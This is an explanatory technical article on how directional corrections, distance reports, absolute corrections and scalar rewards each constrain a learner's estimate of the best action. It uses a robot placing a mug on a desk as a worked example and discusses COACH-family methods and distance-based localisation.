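# Directions, distances and scalar rewards: what each kind of human feedback tells a learner about the right action

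## A teacher, a learner and an unknown best action

Many systems improve because a person watches what they do and responds. The person is the teacher and the system is the learner. The learner may be a robot arm, a car or a language model, and the response may be a push on the arm, a turn of the wheel, a few words or a score out of ten. In experiments, a program often replaces the person because few people are willing to answer the same question thousands of times.

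A teacher can respond to a learner's action by indicating which way it should change, how far it is from the right action, or how good it was as a single number. A teacher who knows the right action can also name it. These responses differ in how much information they give the learner, and each leaves a different set of actions that could still be right. In simple cases, one can draw this set on paper.

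### A mug on a desk

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that has to learn its new owners' preferences, including where they want things put. Suppose the robot has to set a mug of coffee on a desk while an owner works. The state is everything about the situation that matters to the choice, such as where the owner sits, where the laptop and papers lie, and which hand the owner drinks with. The action is the spot where the robot puts the mug down. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick a spot in any state.

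The owner cares about several things, such as easy reach, a safe gap between coffee and laptop, and some distance from the edge. The owner's objective is a function that combines these concerns into one number, and researchers often write it as a weighted sum of features. Metz and colleagues represent states and actions as lists of real numbers and assume a true reward function r(s, a) that scores every action a in every state s. The learner cannot access this function. The best action in a state, written a*, is the one with the highest score.

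The desk example assumes a single step, one best spot and an owner with settled preferences. In a task with many steps, an action matters for what it leads to as well as for its immediate result. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, therefore score an action by its action value, Q(s, a), the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted. There may also be more than one best action, since a mug can stand well on either side of a laptop. And Metz and colleagues concede that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by taste and do so inconsistently.

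We measure positions in centimetres from where the robot now puts the mug, first to the right and then towards the back of the desk. The learner's current action is therefore (0, 0). The best action is (3, 4), three centimetres to the right and four further back, which by Pythagoras is 5 centimetres away. We also assume that the owner's satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from the best spot, so the reward for a mug at (x, y) is −[(x − 3)² + (y − 4)²]. At (3, 4) the reward is 0, the highest possible, and at (0, 0) it is −(9 + 16) = −25.

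### What the teacher gives, and what the teacher has to know

A directional correction gives the direction from the learner's action to a better one, but not the distance. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, define it as a vector of length one. In the desk example, the required change is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the correction (0.6, 0.8). A mug fifty centimetres away in the same direction would get the same correction.

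People don't usually give corrections as unit vectors, and some methods require only a direction for each component of the action. In *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals*, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2024) use such corrections to train mobile robots to drive to nearby targets. Each component is marked −1 to decrease it, 0 to leave it alone or 1 to increase it, and the designer fixes the size of the resulting step in advance. For the mug, the correction is (1, 1), meaning "further right and further back", and it would be the same if the best spot were at (4, 3) or (1, 20).

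Schiavi and colleagues define direction differently, as the gradient of Q scaled to length one. This is the direction in which a small change improves the action fastest, and it is zero once the action is optimal. On the desk it is also (0.6, 0.8), but only because the owner minds errors equally on all sides. Suppose the laptop stands just behind the mug's proper place, and an error towards the front or back is nine times as bad as the same error sideways. The objective is then −(x − 3)² − 9(y − 4)². The best spot is still (3, 4), but the direction of fastest improvement from (0, 0) is roughly (0.08, 1.00), almost straight back. A learner that took this for the direction to the best spot would end up well to the left of it. In the running example, the direction always points to a* itself.

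Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar say that a teacher who gives a direction has to know how changes in the action affect the result, but need not know exactly how to act. Schiavi and colleagues make the same case for cues like "more to the left". This seems right for coarse cues and less obviously right for exact ones. Someone who can point along (0.6, 0.8) rather than (0.7, 0.7) already knows which line the best spot lies on, just not where on that line it is. The exact unit vector is an idealisation, useful for seeing the most a direction could convey.

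A distance report gives only how far the learner's action is from the best one, such as 5, and not the direction. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (Moran and Nesterova, 2025) treats the general problem as a game in which one player picks reference points, the other returns the approximate distance from each to a hidden target, and the first tries to locate the target. Satellite positioning works on this principle. In teaching, the learner's action is the reference point.

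Distances are an unusual form of human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists ten kinds of behaviour from which a robot might infer what people want, including demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. Distance is not among them. This may be because a person who can judge the gap in centimetres can usually see the right spot and could point to it just as easily. A distance alone is more natural from an instrument, or from someone with a reason to withhold information. Moran and Nesterova, for example, consider a responder who wants to disclose as little as possible, for privacy or security.

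An absolute correction names the action to take, here (3, 4), so it gives both direction and distance. It matches the required change only because the learner played (0, 0). If the robot had put the mug at (1, 1), the absolute correction would still be (3, 4), but the required change would be (2, 3). An absolute correction is the most demanding feedback to give, because the teacher must know the best action and have a way to express it. Knox, Taylor and Stone note in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that a robot arm with many joints may be too complex for a teacher to control.

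The word "correction" often has a weaker meaning than this. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that makes the behaviour better than it was, and reserves "demonstration" for behaviour it assumes to be optimal. By that definition, moving the mug to (1, 1) is a correction, and so is moving it to any other spot less than 5 centimetres from (3, 4).

A scalar reward is one number for how good the action was. Knox and colleagues include any feedback that can be converted to a number expressing approval or disapproval, such as a spoken "yes" or "no". In their pilot study, students pressed one key to reward a simulated cart or car and another to punish it, and the program treated faster pressing as stronger approval or disapproval. This kind of feedback may require the least skill at the task, because a person can judge how an action turned out without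 knowing which action would have been best. But the teacher must apply the scale consistently and, if the score is to cover more than the last instant, take the action's consequences into account.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, uses the error vector, which points from what the learner did to what it should have done, to distinguish scores from corrections. Evaluative feedback, his term for scores of all sorts, sometimes gives the vector's length but never its direction. A learner that gets only scores therefore has to try alternatives and compare the results. Researchers who study human movement make a similar distinction. In the experiments that *The effect of reward on motor learning* describes, people steer a cursor to a target while the computer rotates the cursor's path away from the path of the hand. A person who sees the cursor miss learns the direction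 and size of the error, but a person told only whether they succeeded or failed learns neither.

### What one answer leaves possible

The consistent set contains every candidate that the feedback so far has not ruled out. A spot on the desk belongs to this set if a truthful teacher would have given the learner the same feedback had that spot been the best one. The learner recovers the best action by shrinking the set, ideally until one spot remains.

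The direction (0.6, 0.8) would be the same if the best spot were at (6, 8) or (0.3, 0.4). It narrows the possibilities to the ray of points (0.6t, 0.8t) with t greater than zero, which runs from the mug through (3, 4) to the back of the desk. The distance report of 5 centimetres rules out (6, 8), which is 10 centimetres away, but allows (5, 0), (0, −5) and even (−3, −4), which is in the opposite direction from (3, 4). The possible spots form the circle x² + y² = 25. The absolute correction leaves only the point (3, 4).

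How much the learner can infer from a reward of −25 depends on what else it has been told. If it knows that the reward is minus the squared distance from the best spot, it can take the square root of 25 and arrive at the same circle of radius 5, so the reward gives it the same information as the distance. If it doesn't know the formula, it can't tell whether −25 is a very bad score or the best one available. An objective that gives −25 at (0, 0) and lower scores everywhere else fits the evidence, and under that objective the mug should stay where it is. If the teacher has at least made clear that a negative score means there is a better spot, the learner can rule out only (0, 0).

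| Feedback | Value on the desk | Spots that could still be the best |
|---|---|---|
| Directional correction | (0.6, 0.8) | The ray from (0, 0) through (3, 4) |
| Distance report | 5 | The circle of radius 5 around (0, 0) |
| Absolute correction | (3, 4) | The point (3, 4) |
| Scalar reward, formula known | −25 | The same circle of radius 5 |
| Scalar reward, formula unknown | −25 | Nearly the whole desk |

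A direction and a distance leave the same number of unknowns only in two dimensions, where the ray and the circle each leave one. If an action has six components, such as the settings of a six-jointed arm, an exact direction still leaves one unknown number, while a distance leaves five because the best action could be anywhere on a sphere.

### Action, policy or objective

Finding the best spot on today's desk is the smallest of three goals a learner might have. Tomorrow the laptop may be on the other side, and then even the absolute correction (3, 4), which fully identified today's best spot, won't identify the new one. Recovering a policy means finding the best action in every state the learner will meet, and no finite number of corrections achieves that without some assumption about how states resemble one another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher will hardly ever correct the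 same state twice when states vary continuously, and they rely on a neural network to carry each correction over to similar states. Schiavi and colleagues instead train a model of the teacher, which then supplies directions in states the teacher never commented on.

The largest target is the objective itself. The candidates are then reward functions, and the learner uses feedback to rule out those under which the teacher's behaviour would make no sense. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. Its reward function has three unknown weights, for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. The comparison eliminates every reward function that favours walking on the rug, which is half of the space of possible weights, but gives no information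 about the weight on reaching the goal. A full demonstration eliminates more, because the person could have shown a path that missed the goal but chose one that reached it.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states that if the teacher never errs and the objective is a weighted sum of features, then demonstrations, comparisons and corrections all reduce to constraints of the form w · (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where w is the list of weights and Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the features of the chosen and the rejected behaviour. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), Jin, Murphey and colleagues show that a robot can learn its objective from the directions of corrections, without their magnitudes. Such constraints never determine the scale of the weights, since doubling every weight satisfies them equally well, but this ambiguity is harmless because the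 doubled objective ranks all behaviour in the same order.

Other ambiguities do affect which action is best. Both objectives for the desk, the one that treats all errors alike and the one that penalises front-to-back errors ninefold, put the best spot at (3, 4), so an absolute correction cannot distinguish them. Suppose a plate covers that spot and the robot must choose between (3, 5) and (5, 4). The first objective scores these −1 and −4, making (3, 5) better, while the second scores them −9 and −4, making (5, 4) better. A learner with the right objective could work out which to choose, here and on any other desk the objective covers, but a learner that had recovered only the best spot, (3, 4), could not.

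### Noise and bias

All of this assumes that the teacher answers exactly. Real answers contain errors, which can be noise or bias. Noise varies from one answer to the next and averages to zero. A teacher who judges the mug's distance by eye might report 4.6, 5.3 and 5.1 centimetres, which average to the true distance of 5. Bias repeats, so averaging does not remove it. A teacher who always underestimates by a centimetre reports 4 each time, and the average of a thousand such reports is still 4. Directions and scores can also be noisy or biased. For example, a teacher is biased if they always point a little too far to the right or score every action too generously.

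Either kind of error can make a strict consistent set exclude the correct answer. A circle of radius 4.6 around (0, 0) does not contain (3, 4), so a learner that treated the first report as exact would have discarded the right spot. Many methods therefore weigh the candidates instead of ruling them out. In the model that Jeon and colleagues use, the probability that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its reward, at a rate set by β. A person with β = 0.1 who must choose between the mug at (0, 0), worth −25, and at (3, 4), worth 0, picks the better spot about 92 percent of the time. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either spot, and as β grows without limit, the probability of an error falls to zero and the model reduces to the strict constraints. The better option is always at least as likely as the worse one, so the model allows for a teacher who sometimes picks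 the worse spot but not for one who picks it more often than the better one.

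## What a direction reveals about the best action

In the desk example, one correction narrowed the possible spots to a ray because we assumed that the owner gave an exact bearing, pointing straight at the best spot. Someone who nudges a robot's arm or says "further back" may mean something weaker. They may be indicating the direction of steepest improvement, where a short move raises the reward fastest, or any improving direction, where a short enough move raises the reward at all. Or they may be giving coordinate signs, which are "more", "less" or "no change" for each component of the action.

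Researchers don't always distinguish these readings. Schiavi and colleagues use steepest improvement. Li and colleagues use the exact bearing in their formal definition, but they also describe a directional correction as an action that improves on the robot's and need not be optimal. A learner that assumes the wrong reading can rule out the best action even when the teacher has made no mistake.

### Two bearings fix a point

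From (0, 0), the direction to the best spot is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the robot next puts the mug at (6, 0) and the owner points again. The mug now needs to move by (−3, 4), which also has length 5, so the new direction is (−0.6, 0.8). The best spot must lie on both rays, (0.6t, 0.8t) and (6 − 0.6s, 0.8s). The second coordinates match only if s = t. The first coordinates then give 0.6t = 6 − 0.6t, so t = 5 and the rays cross at (3, 4). The learner can therefore work out the distance to the best spot from each position, using only the two directions the owner gave.

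The same argument holds in any number of dimensions. Both lines pass through a*, and two different straight lines share at most one point, so a second exact bearing is enough to locate a* even for a six-jointed arm.

The second action only has to lie off the first line. If the robot had tried (1.5, 2), it would have received the same bearing and learned only that the best spot was farther along the line. At (6, 8) the bearing would have reversed, and the robot would have learned only that the spot was somewhere between (0, 0) and (6, 8). So a learner with exact bearings learns more by stepping sideways than by following the first bearing.

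People rarely point that exactly, though, and in three or more dimensions two slightly wrong lines will usually miss each other altogether.

### Steepest improvement gives a half-space

Because of the laptop behind the mug's place, the direction of steepest improvement already differs from the exact bearing to that place. If an error towards the front or back is 25 times as bad as the same error sideways, instead of nine times, the reward is −(x − 3)² − 25(y − 4)². Its gradient, (−2(x − 3), −50(y − 4)), is (6, 200) at (0, 0), about 35 degrees off the bearing.

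A learner therefore can't find the right spot by intersecting the lines along two gradients, as it did with two bearings. The gradient at (6, 0) is (−6, 200), and the line along it meets the gradient line from (0, 0) at (3, 100), 96 centimetres behind the right spot.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. If the robot measured the sideways coordinate in centimetres and the front-to-back coordinate in units of 2 millimetres, the best spot would be at (3, 20), the penalties would be equal, and the gradient at the origin would be (6, 40), which points at the best spot. The direction of steepest improvement therefore depends on the units, whereas a bearing leads to the same spot in any units. This dependence is awkward in robotics, where one action may combine metres per second with radians per second and no choice of units is obviously right.

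The gradient still gives reliable information if the reward is concave, meaning that its graph never rises above any of its tangent planes. Write g for the gradient at the learner's action a. Concavity means that for every other action b,

r(b) ≤ r(a) + g · (b − a).

Now let b be the best action, a*. If a is not optimal, then r(a*) is greater than r(a), and the inequality can hold only if g · (a* − a) > 0. The best action therefore lies in the half-space on the side of a that g points towards. In the desk example, this is the half-plane 6x + 200y > 0, which contains (3, 4) because 6·3 + 200·4 = 818.

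A half-plane narrows down the best action much less than a ray does, and two half-planes do not fix a point. If the robot moves the mug to (0, 8), the gradient becomes (6, −200), and the two answers together leave a thin wedge that opens to the right, between the lines y = −0.03x and y = 8 + 0.03x. Further answers keep shrinking the wedge, but none of them reduces it to a single point unless the learner also knows the shape of the reward.

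### An improving direction rules out almost nothing

The proof doesn't apply if the teacher can name any improving direction. The learner then knows only that the named direction v satisfies v · g > 0, and two vectors can each make an acute angle with g but an obtuse angle with each other.

Take v = (−1, 0.1), which is mostly to the left and slightly back. Its product with the gradient is −6 + 20 = 14, so a short move that way improves the reward. But its product with the required change (3, 4) is −3 + 0.4 = −2.6, so it points away from the best spot. The owner would be truthful in calling v an improvement, because the small gain in depth raises the reward more than the sideways loss lowers it. But a learner that kept only the half-plane on the side of v would discard (3, 4). If it followed v for as long as the reward kept rising, the mug would go from (0, 0) to (−5.6, 0.56). The reward would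 rise from −409 to about −370, but the mug would end up 9.3 centimetres from the right spot instead of 5.

Suppose the learner knows only that the reward is concave and that it increases in direction v from the current action. The learner can then rule out only the current action and the ray directly opposite v, because for every other action, some concave reward peaks there and increases along v. The learner can safely limit its search to the half-plane on v's side only when errors of the same size reduce the reward equally in every direction, since the gradient g then points straight toward the best action.

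The answer gives some information about the objective, because v · g > 0 rules out half of all possible gradients at that action. Cutting-plane methods, covered later, use constraints like this to find the weights in a cost function.

### One sign per coordinate

Coordinate signs can be quite informative. If they show where the best action lies relative to the current one, the answer (1, 1) at (0, 0) places it in the quadrant to the right and behind. In six dimensions, a full set of signs leaves one sixty-fourth of all directions, while half-space feedback always leaves half.

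Signs also allow a binary search on every coordinate at once. Suppose the desk extends 16 centimetres to the right of the mug and 16 behind it. After getting (1, 1) at the origin, the robot tries the middle of the remaining range, (8, 8), and gets (−1, −1). It tries (4, 4) and gets (−1, 0), so the depth is correct. At (2, 4) it gets (1, 0), and at (3, 4) the owner has nothing to correct. With the same range and precision on each coordinate, searching over six joints would take no more rounds than searching over two, though the teacher would have to give six signs each round.

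| What the teacher gives | Answer at (0, 0) | Spots that could still be the best | What the learner must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bearing | (0.6, 0.8) | A ray | The teacher points at a* |
| Steepest improvement | About (0.03, 1.00) | The half-plane 6x + 200y > 0 | The reward is concave |
| Any improving direction | For example (−1, 0.1) | All but (0, 0) and the ray directly opposite | The reward is concave |
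| Coordinate signs | (1, 1) | The quadrant x > 0, y > 0 | The signs refer to a*, not to small changes |

The last assumption can fail too. Suppose the laptop stands at an angle, so that moving the mug to the right helps only if it also moves back. One reward with this property is −(x − 3)² − (y − 4)² + 1.8(x − 3)(y − 4), which is concave and peaks at (3, 4). Its gradient at (0, 0) is (−1.2, 2.6). An owner who thinks about small changes, one coordinate at a time, would answer "left and back". That answer points to a quadrant that does not contain the best spot.

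A simulated teacher's feedback usually points from the learner's action toward the teacher's own. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) used a trained policy in place of the person and took the sign of the policy's action minus the learner's in each coordinate. A person giving directions at a keyboard may not mean the same thing.

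When people taught the learner in a simulated racing game, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues found it better to let one command change several components of the action. "Forward" raised the acceleration and lowered the brake, and "left" turned the wheel and eased off the acceleration. Some of the direction therefore came from the designer's knowledge of driving, not from the teacher.

### COACH: a sign and an assumed step

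Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar proposed COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) in 2015. It uses no reward at all. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out the basic loop:

1. The learner observes the state s and takes the action a that its policy gives, which is a weighted sum of features of the state.
2. The teacher may answer with a sign h, 1 or −1, for each component. If the teacher does not respond, h is 0 and nothing changes.
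3. The program multiplies h by a fixed step size e and treats a + h·e as the target action.
4. A second weighted sum of the same features, H(s), predicts which sign the teacher will give in this state. The program moves this prediction part of the way towards the sign it has just received, at a rate β.
5. The program then adjusts the policy's weights so that its action moves towards the target. The size of the adjustment is proportional to |H(s)|.

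The prediction adapts the step because it reflects whether past corrections agreed. *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) explains that a teacher who wants a large change gives the same sign repeatedly, which drives |H(s)| towards 1, while a teacher who is fine-tuning alternates between "more" and "less", which drives it towards 0.

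The mug's sideways position provides an example. Suppose there is one state, with a single feature equal to 1, and that e = 2 centimetres, β = 0.5 and H starts at 0. The mug is at 0 centimetres and should be at 3. The owner's first "more" raises H to 0.5, so the mug moves 0.5 × 2 = 1 centimetre. The next two raise H to 0.75 and then 0.875, moving the mug to 2.5 and then to 4.25, which is too far. The owner then signals "less". H drops to −0.0625, so the mug moves back only 0.125 centimetres, to 4.125. A second "less" lowers H to about −0.53 and moves the mug to about 3.06.

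COACH treated the first reversal as a sign of fine-tuning when the mug was still more than a centimetre out, so the owner had to repeat the correction to get a proper response. The opposite problem is a step that shrinks so far that corrections have no effect. The version in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) adds a constant to |H(s)| so that every correction moves the policy at least a little.

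People also react late, so when a robot acts many times a second, a teacher's correction applies to an action taken several steps earlier. COACH therefore spreads each correction over recent states, weighting each state by the probability of the corresponding delay.

COACH needs to assume only that a step of a given size in the advised direction makes the action better. It takes that step and waits for the next correction, without inferring which region contains the best action. Even (−1, 0.1) would be acceptable advice on the desk, provided that the owner kept watching and later sent the mug back to the right. This weak assumption is the main contrast with DAgger, a standard imitation method in which the teacher labels the states that the learner visits. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues point out that DAgger's labels are optimal actions, whereas COACH's are improvements on the learner's current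 action.

### Why stored corrections go stale

A corrected action may be better than what the learner does now but worse than what it will do after more training. This hardly matters if the learner uses each correction once and then discards it, but that is wasteful, particularly for a neural network, which needs many examples and tends to forget old ones.

D-COACH, the deep version of COACH, replaces the weighted sums with a neural network and the model H with a replay buffer. After each correction, it stores the state and the target a + h·e in the buffer, then retrains the network on random samples from the buffer. It also retrains at regular intervals between corrections.

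The buffer helps a great deal. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole and on the racing game. A learner with the buffer and a teacher that erred in 20 percent of its corrections did better than a learner with a perfect teacher and no buffer. But these buffers held only 200 corrections for the pole and 1,000 for the car, and new corrections replaced the oldest.

The mug example shows why the size matters. Suppose e is 1 centimetre and each correction moves the mug the full step. The owner signals "more" at 0, 1 and 2, so the buffer holds the targets 1, 2 and 3 for the same desk, and the mug stands at 3, where it belongs. When the program retrains on the buffer, the position with the least squared error across all three targets is their average, 2. Retraining therefore moves the mug a centimetre away from the right spot, and the owner has to correct the same mistake again.

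All of the owner's answers are still true. The mug at 0 did have to move right. But D-COACH stores the target and discards the action that the owner was responding to, which turns the consistent answers "from 0, go right" and "from 1, go right" into the contradictory targets "go to 1" and "go to 2".

*Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* (López Bosque, 2021) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a large buffer fills with contradictory targets and a small one lets the network overfit to recent experience and forget the rest. Its alternative, Batch Deep COACH (BD-COACH), stores the state, the action and the sign separately, and a second network learns to predict the teacher's sign from the state and the action. When the program retrains the policy on an old state, it computes the action the policy would take there now and uses the predicted correction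 for that action. In the mug's case, a good prediction at 3 would be "no change", so the policy would stay where it is.

López Bosque compared D-COACH and BD-COACH on three simulated tasks for a robot arm: sliding a puck into a goal, opening a drawer and pressing a button. She averaged 20 training runs in each condition. D-COACH did worst with the smallest step, most clearly on the puck task, while BD-COACH reached similar success rates with every step size. This fits the explanation, since smaller steps mean more corrections and so more outdated targets in the buffer.

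The direct test of buffer size gave weaker support. With buffers of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 corrections, D-COACH finished slightly better with the smallest on the puck task and, less clearly, on the drawer task. Buffer size made no visible difference on the button task. The gap between D-COACH and BD-COACH was widest when the robot received absolute positions, which made the tasks harder to learn. D-COACH's success rate then fell by around 20 percent on all three tasks, compared with about 5 percent for BD-COACH on the puck and drawer tasks.

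Stronger evidence comes from a diffusion policy, a type of generative model that imitates the actions it is given and was not designed to learn from directions. Li and colleagues trained one on four simulated manipulation tasks. The policy succeeded 96 percent of the time on average when the teacher named the right action, but only 1.5 percent when the teacher gave exact directions and the program turned each one into a target a short step away, a + h·e. Since the directions were exact, the failures came from treating that target as the action to copy. Li and colleagues' own method, CLIC, instead turns each correction into a set of acceptable actions, which can remain valid as the policy improves.

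### Two good actions

So far we have assumed a single best action. Suppose a lamp stands on the desk and its base covers every point within 2 centimetres of (0, 4). The owner is equally happy with the mug to the left of the lamp, at (−3, 4), or to the right, at (3, 4), and may have a different one in mind each time.

Exact bearings can then cross in the wrong place. From (0, 0), the owner points to the right-hand spot, along (0.6, 0.8). From (6, 0), the owner is thinking of the left-hand spot and points along (−9, 4). The two rays meet at (1.5, 2), in front of the lamp, where the owner doesn't want the mug. Both answers were truthful, and the learner can't tell from them that they refer to different spots. It will find out only when it puts the mug at the crossing point and gets another correction.

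Signs can lead to a worse result. When the mug is at (1, 4), on the right-hand part of the lamp's base, the owner says "left", thinking of (−3, 4). When the mug is at (−1, 4), the owner says "right", thinking of (3, 4). A learner that combines these answers concludes that the mug belongs between −1 and 1, which is on top of the lamp. An owner who always chose the nearer spot would say "right" in the first case and "left" in the second, and no position would satisfy both answers. This would be better for the learner, because it could then tell that something was wrong with its assumptions.

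COACH also has trouble here, but for a different reason: it cannot distinguish an owner who is nearly satisfied from one who keeps changing sides. If the owner alternates between "left" and "right" while the mug is in front of the lamp, H(s) shrinks and the steps get smaller, just as they would if the owner were making final adjustments.

A reward with two separate peaks is not concave, so the gradient half-space is also no longer guaranteed to contain the best action. Midway between the peaks, a smooth, symmetrical reward has no sideways slope, so a teacher reporting the direction of steepest improvement might not indicate left or right at the point where moving the mug sideways matters most.

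An absolute correction at least gives the position of one good spot, but a policy that averages (−3, 4) and (3, 4) still ends up on the lamp. To use either kind of feedback, the learner needs a policy that can represent two separate peaks. It also has to work out which peak each answer refers to, and a direction may not be enough to tell. For example, both spots are to the left of (6, 0), so "left" could refer to either.

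Li and colleagues prove that their sets narrow down to optimal actions only where the optimal actions form one connected region. For states with several such regions, they rely on a policy flexible enough to represent them all. In their experiments with directional corrections, a flexible policy succeeded 94 percent of the time at placing a square nut on a peg, a task they class as having several distinct good actions. A policy with a single peak succeeded 6.5 percent of the time, although it had reached 63 percent when the teacher gave the actions themselves. The gap between the policies was smaller on another task of the same class, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, where the single-peak policy succeeded 73 percent of the time with directions and the flexible policy 85 percent.

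## What a distance reveals, alone and with a direction

Two exact bearings let a learner work out a distance that the teacher never gave. Several distances can likewise give it a direction. Suppose the owner of the desk says only how far the mug is from its proper place. At (0, 0) the report is 5 centimetres. The robot moves the mug to (6, 0), and the report is 5 again. The best spot must lie on both circles:

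x² + y² = 25 and (x − 6)² + y² = 25.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 12x − 36 = 0, so x = 3 and y is either 4 or −4. We will call an action at which the learner gets a report a probe. The two possible spots, (3, 4) and (3, −4), are mirror images across the line through the first two probes. A third probe at (0, 4) would distinguish them, because it is 3 centimetres from (3, 4) and about 8.5 from (3, −4). A probe at (3, 0) would not help, because it is 4 centimetres from both.

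A very rough direction could replace the third distance. If the owner says "further back" at (0, 0), only (3, 4) fits. An exact direction and a distance from the same action are enough to fix the best spot. If they come from different actions, more than one spot may fit. For example, the ray from (0, 0) along (0.6, 0.8) meets the circle of radius 5 around (6, 0) at both (3, 4) and (1.32, 1.76).

### One more probe than there are dimensions

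Subtraction works in any number of dimensions. Let p₀, p₁ and so on be the probes and d₀, d₁ and so on the reported distances. Each report says that

dᵢ² = ‖pᵢ‖² − 2pᵢ · a* + ‖a*‖².

The awkward term ‖a*‖² is the same in every equation, so subtracting the equation for p₀ from the others removes it:

2(pᵢ − p₀) · a* = ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖p₀‖² − dᵢ² + d₀².

These equations are linear in a*. Solving for an action with d components takes d equations, and so d + 1 probes. The desk's three probes give 12x = 36 and 8y = 16 − 9 + 25 = 32, so a* = (3, 4).

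The probes must not all lie on one line in two dimensions, in one plane in three, or in one hyperplane in general. *Single-Source Localization as an Eigenvalue Problem* (Larsson, Larsson and colleagues, 2025) shows that probes on a line leave two solutions in two dimensions and a circle of them in three. With only d probes there are usually two candidates, as in the desk example. *An impossible utopia in distance geometry* (2021) gives the general procedure for finding both.

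A six-jointed arm therefore needs seven exact distances but only two exact bearings. Distances take more rounds because each one supplies a single number, while a bearing in six dimensions supplies five independent numbers. The seven distances still supply fewer numbers in total than the two bearings, seven rather than ten, to find the six unknowns.

### An unknown unit or a constant error

A teacher may judge distances consistently but in a unit the learner doesn't know. Suppose the owner's reports at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 4) are 10, 10 and 6. Let λ be the number that converts a squared report into squared centimetres. The first two reports are equal, so they still give x = 3. The third gives 8y − 64λ = 16, which has two unknowns. Adding the circle equation leaves two possible spots, (3, 4) and (3, 8.5), each with its own value of λ. A fourth probe at (3, 0), with a report of 8, gives 6x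 − 36λ = 9. Then λ is 1/4 and y is 4, so the owner is reporting in half-centimetres.

A constant error also adds one unknown, which moving the mug can reveal but averaging cannot remove. If the owner always underestimates by a centimetre, the reports from the four probes are 4, 4, 2 and 3. If c is the constant error, the true distance is the report minus c, and squaring it gives a c² term that cancels on subtraction, as ‖a*‖² did. The equations become x = 3, 8y + 4c = 28 and 6x + 2c = 16, so c = −1 and y = 4. A learner that treated the first three reports as exact would have put the mug at (3, 3.5).

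Satellite receivers face the same problem because their clocks are off by an unknown amount, which shifts every measured distance equally. Boutin and Kemper (2023) prove in *Global Positioning* that d + 2 probes determine both the position and the offset for almost all positions, if the probes don't all lie in one hyperplane. With d + 1 probes, the geometry determines whether there are one or two solutions. On the desk, three of the owner's shortened reports happen to be enough, because the second solution would require negative distances.

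Ignoring a constant error in the reported distances can leave a learner with many equally good estimates of the best action, all of them wrong. Larsson and colleagues place four probes evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the teacher reports a distance of 1.65 from each. A teacher who overestimates by 0.65 would give these reports if the best action were at the centre. A standard method, which minimises the squared errors in the squared distances, instead returns every point on a circle of radius 0.85 around the centre. If the learner treats the offset as unknown, it can infer from the equal reports that the best action is exactly at the centre.

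| What the learner can assume | Probes needed in d dimensions | On the desk | Six joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | d + 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Distances in an unknown unit | d + 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Distances with an unknown constant error | d + 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Both an unknown unit and a constant error | d + 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Only the order of the distances | No finite number is enough | – | – |
| Exact bearings, for comparison | 2 | 2 | 2 |

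### When only the order is reliable

Many people could say that one spot is closer than another to the best spot, even if they couldn't reliably estimate either distance. Suppose the learner trusts only the ranking of the owner's reports, with (0, 4) closest to the best spot, then (3, 0), then (0, 0). The best spot is closer to (3, 0) than to (0, 0), so it lies to the right of x = 1.5, the line midway between them. It is also closer to (0, 4) than to (3, 0), so 4y − 3x > 3.5. Together these conditions define a wedge that contains (3, 4) but also (50, 60). Comparing (0, 4) with (0, 0) doesn't narrow the wedge further, because that ranking follows from the other two.

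Each pair of probes thus gives a half-space, and the numbers give no more information than answers to "which was closer?" Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, calculate how many such answers it takes to find a point. If the pairs are random, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the permitted error, so halving the error takes about twice as many comparisons. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers takes far fewer comparisons. To halve a 16-centimetre range of depths, the robot can compare (0, 4) with (0, 12), whose dividing line is y = 8. Ten such comparisons narrow the range to less than a fifth of a millimetre.

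### Close probes magnify errors

A learner that improves gradually tends to try actions close to its previous ones, and nearby probes make poor use of distances. If the second probe were at (0.5, 0) instead of (6, 0), its true distance from the best spot would be 4.72 centimetres. If the owner overstated that distance by a millimetre, the learner would calculate x = 2.05 instead of 3, and the spot it found behind the line would be 1.1 centimetres from the right one. With the probe at (6, 0), the same error would put the spot only 0.1 centimetres off.

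This happens because the learner subtracts squared distances. *Global and Asymptotically Efficient Localization from Range Measurements* (2022) shows that squaring a distance d with an error r produces an error of 2dr + r². The learner then divides by twice the spacing of the probes, which is 12 for the distant pair but only 1 for the close pair. The angles also matter, and *Measurement Errors in Range-Based Localization Algorithms for UAVs* (2020) finds that three distances locate a target best when the smallest angle between their directions is close to 60 degrees.

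When the probes are close together, the learner is in effect measuring a direction. The distance falls from 5 to 4.72 over half a centimetre, a rate of about 0.57 per centimetre, which is close to 0.6, the sideways part of the bearing (0.6, 0.8). A teacher who can point would provide this information without the subtraction that makes it so sensitive to error.

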